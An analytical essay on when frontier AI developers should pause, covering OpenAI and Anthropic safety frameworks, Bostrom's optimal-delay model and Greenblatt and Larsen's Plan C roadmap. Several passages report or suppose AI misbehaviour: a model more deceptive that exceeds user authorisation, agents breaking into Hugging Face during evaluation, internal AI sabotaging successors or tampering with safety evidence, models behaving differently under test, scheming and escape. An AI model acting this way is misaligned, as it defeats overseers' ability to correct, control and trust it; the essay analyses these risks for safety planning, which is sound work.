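OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. Unlike Anthropic's promise, these rules cover cyber capabilities and do not depend on OpenAI being ahead.

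OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A rival's release is easier to verify than the loss of a lead. But under this clause the least careful company can still weaken everyone else's safeguards, which is what Anthropic feared would happen if it paused.

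In August 2026 OpenAI came close to the situation in the cyber example. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested its upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A safeguard that lets a company resume may therefore also slow it down afterwards.

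### Whether a test before release comes too late

A check before public release can work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed what users had authorised. But a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Alaga and Schuett had warned in 2023 that testing itself can be dangerous, because testers have to draw out the behaviour they fear. They compared some evaluations to experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

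Internal deployment creates a slower danger. Anthropic says that AI systems working inside an AI company could sabotage the training of their successors, or tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. When the company tested the next model for release, it might rely on results that the previous model had corrupted. Yet version 3.0 gave Anthropic 30 days to publish an assessment after deciding that a model used internally posed significant new risks, so staff could be using the model for weeks before outsiders learned of them.

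OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also trains its frontier models without live internet access. Earlier reviews catch more of the danger, but reviewers know less about the finished model, so they have to rely more on containment.

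Governments could require the same of every developer. In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation that includes risk assessments and mandatory testing (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants the assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

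Testing earlier does not help if the test misses the capability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Future models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

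The tested model may differ from the one people use. Alaga and Schuett noted that outside auditors tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. Developers also update models after release, and Karnofsky pointed out in 2023 that better tools and methods can make even an unchanged model more dangerous. A model that passes therefore needs new tests whenever the model, tools or methods change, so a pause that starts only after a failed test depends on developers continuing to look for failures.

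A developer could withhold every model that failed a safety test and still use those models to build better ones, so even a perfect test before release would not remove all the danger. Anthropic seems to recognise this. In an October 2026 roadmap, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company said that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models might need to be paired with measures on the speed of AI research.

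## Pausing between building and launching: Bostrom's calculation of the best delay

Alaga and Schuett wanted a developer to stay paused until its model was safe enough, but they left open how safe that was and what would be lost by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate both. He asks how long people who want to live as long as possible should wait before launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In many of the cases he tried, they should build the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before fully deploying it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

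Bostrom compares the launch to a risky heart operation. If the patient puts it off, surgeons may get better at it, but the disease may kill the patient first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. The launch becomes safer during a pause, but people who might have lived for centuries die in the meantime.

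### What Bostrom counts

Bostrom adds up the years that people alive today can expect to live, and gives no weight to people who might be born later. Philosophers call this view person-affecting. He told commenters that he would not endorse it as a complete view of ethics, but thought it might be part of a better one. He had planned a second analysis that included future generations, but warned that he might never write it.

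The average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom turns this into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone.

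If people could only launch now or never, launching would lengthen their lives on average as long as the risk was below 97%. A 4% chance of 1,400 years averages 56 years, which is more than the 40 years they would have without launching. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a commenter that he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable, since the calculation ignores much that matters. For example, it ignores the option of launching later.

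### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom first assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. If the risk of launching today is P0, then:

risk of launching after t years = P0 × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the speed of safety work. If the risk halves each year, λ is 0.693. The yearly death rate is m0 before the launch and m1 after it.

Suppose the risk has come down to P and people are deciding whether to wait a little longer. At the current rates, a year's wait has these effects, measured in full post-launch lifetimes per person:

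- The chance of surviving the launch goes up by λP.
- A share m0 of people die during the wait. A fraction P of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is m0(1 − P).
- People get a year of ordinary life before the launch. It is worth m1, or one year in 1,400.

Waiting pays while λP + m1 is greater than m0(1 − P). Solving for P shows that people should wait until the risk falls to:

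P* = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + λ)

Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix, where he writes out the expected years of life for every possible launch date and finds the date that gives the most. He states it as a length of time, which comes to:

best delay = ln(P0 ÷ P*) ÷ λ

If the risk is already below P*, the best delay is zero.

If the launch risk starts at 50% and halves every year, P* is 0.0243 ÷ 0.718, or about 3.4%, and the risk falls to that level after 3.9 years. In the first month of waiting, the risk falls by about 2.8 percentage points, while 0.2% of people die, half of whom would have died in the launch anyway. After 3.9 years, another month lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, which no longer makes up for the deaths.

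Bostrom's condition for resuming is a level of risk, and the pause lasts until the risk falls to that level. But nobody knows how to measure whether a launch has a 3% or a 10% chance of killing everyone. Testers can attack a safeguard hundreds of times to estimate how often it fails, but they cannot launch a superintelligence repeatedly to estimate how often it kills everyone.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

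The delays in the next table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch levels follow from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Level at which to launch (P*) | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
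| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

The best delay is longest when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Very fast work soon removes most of the risk, leaving little reason to wait longer, while very slow work reduces it too little to make up for the deaths during the wait. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that year. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by between 7% and 8% a year.

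The best delay can therefore be short either because safety work reduces the risk quickly or because it is too slow to help the people waiting. If the risk falls by 99% a year, people launch after a year at a risk of 0.5%. If it falls by 1% a year, they launch at once and accept a 50% chance that everyone dies. A company could quote the second result as an argument against pausing, although it would be better evidence that the company needed a different approach to safety.

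Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. People may care less about distant years, so he discounts them by 3% a year. He supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he also includes risk aversion. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, halving yearly |
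|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | None | 3.9 years |
| Discounting | 2.6 years | 29 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good | None | None | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

These preferences change the best delay by only a few months when safety work is fast, but when it is slow they can turn an immediate launch into a wait of decades. People who expect slow progress on safety therefore can't rely much on any single number in Bostrom's tables. He advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

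### The burst of safety work once the system exists

So far the model gives a developer no reason to pause at one stage of development rather than another. Bostrom favors pausing late because he expects safety work to go much faster once the system exists. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on the final one. They do not know its design, so they cannot test much of what matters.

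Once they have the system, they can run it in confinement, raise its capabilities slowly and watch how it fails. They can build their monitoring around the actual weights, and they can use the system itself to help with the research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems, and he divides the time after the system exists into stages. This is how a risk of 20% would fall in one of his scenarios:

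| Stage | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The windfall reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year, but it lasts less than four months, so it removes only 30% of the risk. Researchers remove about half of the risk over the first 1.3 years.

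With these stages, Bostrom finds that if the system already exists and has a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months. The second pause is shorter because the risk falls from 20% to about 12% before it starts.

This set of results covers eight scenarios at seven levels of starting risk, which makes 56 cases. In 12 of them, it is best to launch at once. In 32 of the other 44, the best pause is exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points when Bostrom assumes that safety work slows down. In a case where the best pause is 1.3 years, for example, the risk is falling by 25% a year just before then. At that rate, by the simple formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 7.8%. The risk is still 10.5% after 1.3 years, so it was right to wait that long.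 But the yearly fall then drops to 5%, and at that rate waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 32%, so it is best to launch immediately.

Most of these pause lengths are therefore assumptions Bostrom put into the model. He suggests that the first burst might last "weeks to months" and the next stage about a year, but he has no measurements for either. If the fast progress lasted three years, many of the best pauses would be longer. The model does support the more general conclusion that a developer should not launch while safety work is still progressing quickly and the risk is more than a few percent.

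Bostrom's model also lets people choose how fast to build the system. Suppose again that it would normally arrive in five years and that the launch risk is 20% today. The best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than without hurrying or pausing, because five years of work before the system exists would remove 41% of the risk, while 1.3 years of work with the real system would remove 48%. If the risk starts at 80%, however, people should take five years to build the system and then pause for another three.

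The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to stop before building the next system, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's advice. His advice depends on how much researchers can learn from the real system that they could not learn from its predecessors. They may learn less than he assumes if the system recognises tests and behaves well during them, or if it gives them misleading help. They may also not realise that they have built it. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, without a single launch. A company would then have to decide at each step whether its latest model was the one to pause for, and hurrying to build that model only makes sense if the company will recognise it.

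### Tests in place of a fixed length

All these calculations assume that people know the risk when the pause begins. Bostrom also built a version in which they learn about it through tests. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

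The average of the seven starting risks is 50%, so by the first test the expected risk is 40%. Under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence), a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. But a system with a 16% chance of killing everyone would still pass 84% of the time.

The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a comparison between this rule and the best fixed pause for people with the same uncertainty but no tests:

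| When the system exists, and yearly fall in risk in the third stage | Best fixed pause | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Now, 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| In 5 years, 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| In 20 years, 10% | 3.6 months | 3 months | 4.2% | 4.2% |

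Tests can lengthen or shorten the average pause, and they can even raise the average risk at launch if people save enough time in return. The length of the pause varies widely with the true starting risk. In the first row, people wait 1.4 years on average if the starting risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. If they had known that the risk was 1%, they would have launched at once, so they wait those 1.4 years only because they have to find out.

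By Bostrom's measure of welfare, tests improve the outcome by less than 4% in every scenario. He attributes this partly to having made the tests rare and weak. In the scenario of the first row, researchers run only two tests in the first 1.3 years. A real developer could test far more often, and failed tests would also show its researchers what to fix. But Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A company with a limited lead would also find it very hard to plan a pause that could last anywhere from one year to nine.

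### How much a delay costs in lives

The length of the wait hardly depends on the 1,400-year figure, which attracted many objections. If people lived for a million years after the launch, the 3.9-year delay in the first example would be about two weeks shorter. If they gained only 20 years, the delay would be 5.4 years.

The death rate before the launch matters much more, and Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year is too high for choosing a delay. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. An average of 40 years left to live is the right number for choosing between launching now and never launching. For choosing between launching this year and next year, the relevant number is how many people die in between, and most people will die much later.

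| Yearly death rate | Delay from 50% risk, halving yearly | Delay from 20% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (someone very old or ill) | 2.0 years | None |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average) | 3.9 years | 8 months |
| 0.8% (actual deaths) | 5.6 years | 10.8 years |

The last figure is slightly too long because people alive today get older while they wait. Still, by Bostrom's own standard, the best pause grows from eight months to about ten years if the formula uses the number of people who actually die. Discounting future years by 3% would lengthen the two delays to 2.6 years and about 13 years, leaving them still far apart.

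The table also shows that people's interests conflict. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects for everyone after the launch, so they would gain no extra years from launching this year rather than next. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should therefore choose a shorter delay.

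Death rates could also change during the pause. If new medicines brought them down to the post-launch level, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years with a 3% discount rate but lengthen to 5.1 years with a 1.5% rate. One commenter objected that Bostrom admits how much such medicines would matter but never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause as late as possible.

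Systems close to superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start a war, which would shorten the best pause. If the death rate doubled to 5% a year during the pause, the best pause would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. A 2.5% yearly chance that the confined system escaped and killed everyone would shorten it by the same amount. The main model leaves out such accidents inside the company because it assumes that a system can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. A developer cannot ignore that possibility after the Hugging Face break-in.

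### Future generations and consent

Many commenters rejected Bostrom's standard altogether. In his model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 20% of people. To anyone who cares about future generations it is much worse, because humanity continues when people die of old age and others are born, but not if a launch kills everyone.

One reader reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they gave up nothing. In every case where Bostrom's basic table has an immediate launch, the rerun gave a delay of at least four years. The reader also found a misprint in that table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a delay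 of 31.4 years, not the printed 14.3.

A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would replace the ordinary death rate in the formula with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If we set that chance at 0.1% for illustration and ignore any such risk after the launch, the 3.9-year delay becomes 8.4 years and the eight-month delay becomes 29 years. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on such a view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He and these commenters therefore disagree largely about which lives to count, and better evidence about AI would not settle that.

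Bostrom defended his choice by arguing that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A commenter replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and much further for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would see human extinction as a catastrophe even if nobody alive suffered. Both may be right, because governments can care far less about future people than about present ones and still care enough to accept a longer delay, as the 10% example shows.

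In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström called the conclusion reckless. He accused Bostrom of leaving himself the excuse that he only calculated what one standard implies. Häggström thought a researcher is also responsible for which standard he chooses to study and publish first. Bostrom writes that his analysis implies no particular policy. But he also states without qualification that surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette, and that is true only for someone who accepts his standard, since an ordinary operation risks only the patient's life.

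Häggström notes that Bostrom sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. Bostrom does so only in the simplest version of his delay model, when safety work makes no progress. Once he adds discounting, he recommends never launching in that case. A 50% risk is a fairer example, because even in the version with risk aversion, Bostrom recommends accepting it if waiting will not reduce it.

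Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not ask what people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on this. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent".

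Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar objection in the comments. He argued that counting years of life does not capture people's wishes for their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense. Bostrom answered that in his comparison the patient still decides, and that one can study a choice without settling who should make it. He thought people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, was roughly balanced by concern for their parents. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the comparison works less well for a company, because a leading developer that followed Bostrom's rule would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom it had not asked.

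### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom's formula assumes that someone can start and end the pause at will. Since nobody has that much control, he also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They include an overhang and lost credibility after a false alarm, both of which critics of the 2023 letter had raised.

If a pause does not bind everyone, the work may move to less scrupulous companies, uncooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where outsiders could see less of it and someone might more easily use AI to seize power. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Even a failed campaign for a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically important and make them compete harder.

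Within a country, lawmakers might write clumsy rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. Officials might need so much power to enforce a pause that the country became more authoritarian. A recession could follow, and people with less hope for the future might fight harder over what they had. Some campaigners for a pause could become violent, and AI companies could respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and shutting out safety researchers. During the pause, people would remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI systems.

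A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. The officials in charge might always be healthy people with little to lose personally by waiting another year. In Bostrom's model, the target level of risk stays the same while the actual risk falls, so after one year the recommended wait is a year shorter. It does not reset to three years every time someone runs the model, as one commenter thought. The pause would keep being extended only if people abandoned the target.

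Another commenter replied that many of these are failures to pause properly, such as a ban on training that still allows research on algorithms. A successful pause would avoid them. But governments have to choose before they know whether their pause will succeed, so they have to account for the chance of failure. Bostrom doesn't help them much with this, since he doesn't estimate the probability of any item on the list or the damage it would do. He also says that calls for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

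### The rival missing from the model

Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no regulator or treaty to enforce it. It is also unlikely to last forever, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, that competitor might agree to stop too. However, Bostrom notes that it is unclear who leads now and that any lead is "a small number of months".

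Bostrom's formulas don't include competitors. If a developer paused alone, its pause would last for Bostrom's best delay or its lead over competitors, whichever is shorter, much as it would under Anthropic's policy.

In nearly every case in which Bostrom recommends a pause, the seven-week lead of September 2026 would determine its length. Even at the fastest rate in his staged model, seven weeks of safety work would reduce a 20% risk only to 17%. If the leading American companies paused together and used their average seven-month lead over Chinese developers, they could reduce the 20% risk to about 13%. They would have time for the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one.

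In Bostrom's model, one successful launch ends the danger, but the danger may also remain if there is a rival. Suppose the leader launches after seven weeks at a risk of 17%, and a less careful rival launches a month later at a risk of 30%. If the two risks are independent and nothing stops the second launch, the chance of a catastrophe is about 42%. The leader's pause would have lowered that chance by only about two percentage points, from 44%. The pause would do much more good if the first system could protect people from the second, or if the leader used the time to help its rival become safer.

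If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, neither could stop alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that both countries then suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. He prefers this to a treaty with no end date, like the one Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose, because he fears a strictly enforced global ban would become permanent.

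## Pausing when AI can take over AI research: a plan for a lead of a few months

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems that might not be aligned. He starts with the rivals that Bostrom's calculations leave out, asks how much time a developer can expect to have, and plans the safety work to fit that time. If a company has a lead of a few months, he thinks it should keep building until its AI could take over AI research, then pause until most of the lead is gone.

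### Plans for different amounts of time

The plans that Greenblatt set out in October 2025 form a ladder, from the most time to the least.

| Plan | Where the time comes from | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading company's own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |

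In the lowest of his plans, Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort and the main task is to build political will. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These estimates are one researcher's judgements and nobody can test them, but they explain why he much prefers Plan A. He still concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, based on how likely and how dangerous he thought each plan was.

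The seven-week lead of September 2026 is slightly too short for Plan C, but if the leading American companies all stopped together, they would have a lead of about seven months, which is well within the plan's range.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen developed Plan C further in a 2026 alignment roadmap, which they call a very rough draft. The roadmap supplements *AI 2040*, a set of recommendations for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Greenblatt and Larsen widen the range of leads to between one and 12 months, which includes the September lead.

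They also assume that a responsible company is ahead, and that its leaders would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. But they expect those leaders to lean towards continuing, and to accept a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning. The plan could also suit a US government that wanted to make its companies as safe as possible without losing to China. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to do something much less reasonable than this plan, and don't predict that anyone will follow it.

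### What the company does before it pauses

The roadmap has four phases: preparation, getting useful safety work out of AI, the pause, and the time after handoff. Handoff is when the company lets AI systems run AI development and safety work in place of people.

Preparation lasts until AI either speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. A threefold speed-up means the company does as much thinking and programming as if its researchers worked three times as fast. Its overall progress does not triple, because experiments still take time and computing power.

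Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) use a different measure in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how companies might build superhuman AI. Their "progress multiplier" measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress overall, taking into account the time experiments take to run. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. A threefold gain in labour would normally give a multiplier well below three, so the numbers in the two works aren't directly comparable.

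Greenblatt and Larsen do not want the company to pause during preparation. They think AI at this stage is too weak to be a major threat to humanity's survival by itself, and too weak to speed up safety research much. Pausing then would use up lead time that would be more valuable later.

Both conditions change in the second phase. The AI may now be scheming, meaning it secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, and it may be capable enough to do serious damage if nobody stops it. It is also becoming very useful for safety research. The company keeps making its AI more capable and has it do as much of this research as possible, while people who do not fully trust it supervise its work.

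The company also uses AI to try to gain more time. AI could help design ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement, or produce demonstrations that convince a government of the danger. If a company with a four-month lead had evidence that persuaded the US government to secure two years for safety work, it would move from Plan C to Plan B, which would be worth far more than anything it could do with the four months alone. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore make gaining time a priority before and during the pause.

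### The trigger

The company pauses when its AI's general capabilities would be sufficient for handoff if the AI were also aligned. Greenblatt and Larsen call this level "Min-H", for minimum handoff. Such an AI could at least automate AI research and continue technical safety work, once its developers had drawn out its abilities and improved a few narrow skills.

The trigger is about ability, so even an entirely untrustworthy AI can meet it. A system that can choose research questions, run the experiments and judge the results as well as the company's best people would meet the trigger even if it deceived them about its aims. An honest and helpful system that needs a person to choose every research question and check every argument would not meet it, however much it speeds up programming.

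Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer pauses because a test has revealed a danger. In this plan, the company pauses even if every test goes well, because it is about to give up much of its ability to correct mistakes. It uses the pause to find out whether the AI is aligned and, if it isn't, to align it.

Greenblatt and Larsen have three main reasons for choosing this point. First, like Bostrom, they expect safety work to go faster once researchers have a more capable system to study and work with. Second, the company has little to gain by making its AI more capable before handoff, because the AI can already do the necessary work. Third, a smarter system would be harder to supervise. Once people can't keep up with their AI, they have to slow it down until they understand its results, so a smarter AI would not give them more research they could use.

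Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, gives a rough idea of the capability level. He would first hand off to AI systems with no more raw ability than the top human experts. Such systems might still run more than 30 times as fast as people. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, easier to align and less damaging if stolen.

The argument also assumes that the company can reach this point without a disaster. If its AI is likely to escape or corrupt its successors before then, the company may never get to use the lead it saved for the pause. Some sceptics of plans like this think that any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research will already be too dangerous to rely on. If they are right, the company could never pause with AI that is both capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

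Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously. Alignment research includes questions on which there is very little data, and an AI might need to learn as efficiently as the best human experts to handle them. But an AI that learned this efficiently could train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and might become vastly superhuman within a month. In that case, the pause would start with a much more dangerous system than planned.

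Larsen guesses, with 80% confidence, that the speed-up in AI research will be between five and 100 times when AI reaches the trigger. The number depends on which skills AI learns last. If AI becomes excellent at programming long before it can handle confusing conceptual questions, research may be moving extremely fast by the time handoff becomes possible. Recognising the trigger in a real company is also difficult.

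### What a month is worth at different stages

The company can use its lead only once, so the plan depends heavily on later months being worth more than earlier ones. In a debate about slowing AI, one commenter guessed that an extra year of safety research with fairly advanced AI might be worth ten times as much as a year with existing systems. The commenter added that companies and governments would be more willing to slow down once they saw clear signs of danger.

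The guess of ten came with no calculation. In one of his estimates for the roadmap, Greenblatt uses a formula:

speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research labour)^0.6

He expects safety research to speed up less because its results are harder to check. Developers can train AI to write programs that pass tests, but they have no such test for an argument about how a future system will behave. AI systems are also good at producing philosophy that sounds right but is wrong. But safety research depends more on labour and less on computing power than AI research in general, so plentiful AI labour should help it more.

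The table applies the formula to a four-month pause.

| Speed-up of AI research labour | Speed-up of safety research | Safety work in four months, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 8 months |
| 5 times | 2.6 times | 11 months |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 20 months |
| 46 times | 10 times | 40 months |
| 100 times | 16 times | 63 months |

The tenfold guess is therefore right if AI makes research labour 46 times faster. That is within Larsen's range for the trigger, but at the bottom of the range a month of safety work achieves only as much as 2.6 ordinary months. Greenblatt thinks that safety research will fall slightly further behind once AI is better than any human programmer, so the last two rows are probably too optimistic.

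A common reply is that some research has to be done in sequence. Researchers have to discover that a theory is wrong before they look for a better one, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make that process ten times faster. The commenter answered that scientists also need evidence to replace a bad theory, and that more of the relevant evidence will exist later.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work has to go at human speed. Suppose that people must do a share h of it themselves, and AI does the rest s times as fast. Then:

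overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If people have to do a fifth of the work, AI that is 20 times as fast as a person makes the whole project 4.2 times as fast, and AI that is 500 times as fast only raises this to 5.0. A project that would have taken a year without AI takes 2.9 months with the slower AI and 2.4 months with the faster one. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold gain is impossible if people have to do more than a tenth of the work. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, compared the same two speeds and argued that the faster AI would bring little benefit, because people would still need at least a few months to work out how to make handoff safe.

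Some research steps have to happen one after another, which makes a late pause less productive than the table suggests, but this isn't a reason to pause early. A four-month pause postpones handoff by four months whether the company takes it this year or next. Either way, researchers who need calendar time get the same four months, and they can start their slow work now without waiting for a pause.

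A more serious difficulty is that the lead may have shrunk by then, because a rival whose own research has sped up closes the gap sooner. The lead would keep its length only if the rival followed exactly the leader's path, some months behind. If the rival speeds up at the same time as the leader instead, then:

safety work done, in ordinary months = lead at ordinary speed × speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of the rival

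A company with a six-month lead gets six months of safety work if it pauses before any speed-up. If it waits until safety research is 1.9 times as fast but its rival is three times as fast, it gets less than four months. If safety research is instead 5.1 times as fast and the rival only twice as fast, it gets 15 months.

So waiting is better if safety research speeds up more than the rival does. In Greenblatt's formula, safety research speeds up less than AI research labour, which counts against waiting. But a rival's overall progress also speeds up less than its labour, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Nobody has measured which of the two will speed up more. Even if researchers get no more work done during a late pause, they will have a better system to study, and that may be enough to justify pausing late.

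### Reasons to stop sooner or go further

Greenblatt and Larsen treat the trigger as a default and describe cases in which the company should choose another point.

If the company can't supervise its AI safely all the way to the trigger, it could stop at the last point where it still can. Greenblatt and Larsen admit this is a natural place to pause. But under Plan C they would probably accept some risk of losing control earlier in return for more time to prepare for handoff. They are comparing two risks that nobody knows how to measure, so a careful company could reasonably stop sooner.

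A company with a large lead could pause at both points. With a 12-month lead, for instance, it could pause for three months while its AI is still easy to supervise, continue to the trigger, pause for another eight months and keep one month in reserve. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect many companies following Plan C to have that much time.

Poor security can also make an early slowdown sensible. Suppose that American companies can coordinate, and that Chinese developers get most of their progress from stolen models and methods. If the Americans slow down, there is less to steal, so the Chinese slow down too. The Americans could then move at the speed China would manage alone and lose almost none of their lead. They might never fully stop, or they might match China's speed until the trigger and pause there. But if Chinese developers turned out to be making most of their progress on their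 own, the slowdown would use up the lead much sooner than planned.

The company might also have reasons to go past the trigger before handing off. It might have a method it is confident will prevent scheming in smarter systems, but still have other preparations to finish. Its researchers might find that their AI's limited ability slows them more than their own need to understand the results. Or it might have decided against handoff and need more capable AI for something else, such as research on improving human intelligence. Under Plan D, the safety team may have no say in the decision, and would then have to do its work on whatever system the company has built.

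A company that wants to keep going could use any of these as an excuse. Greenblatt warns in the Redwood Research post that developers will be biased towards making AI more capable, possibly in the name of safety, and towards delaying handoff because it sounds frightening. He therefore favours a strong default of handing off when AI is close to the minimum level of ability required. This helps only if the company can identify that minimum, and Greenblatt concedes that nobody knows exactly which skills handoff requires.

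### Why the company keeps part of its lead

Greenblatt and Larsen want the pause to use most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems will need some of that time after handoff. They then have to solve a hard problem, developing successors that are more capable and still aligned while staying ahead of less careful projects or finding a way to stop them. A company that paused until its rival caught up would leave its AI systems no time to do this.

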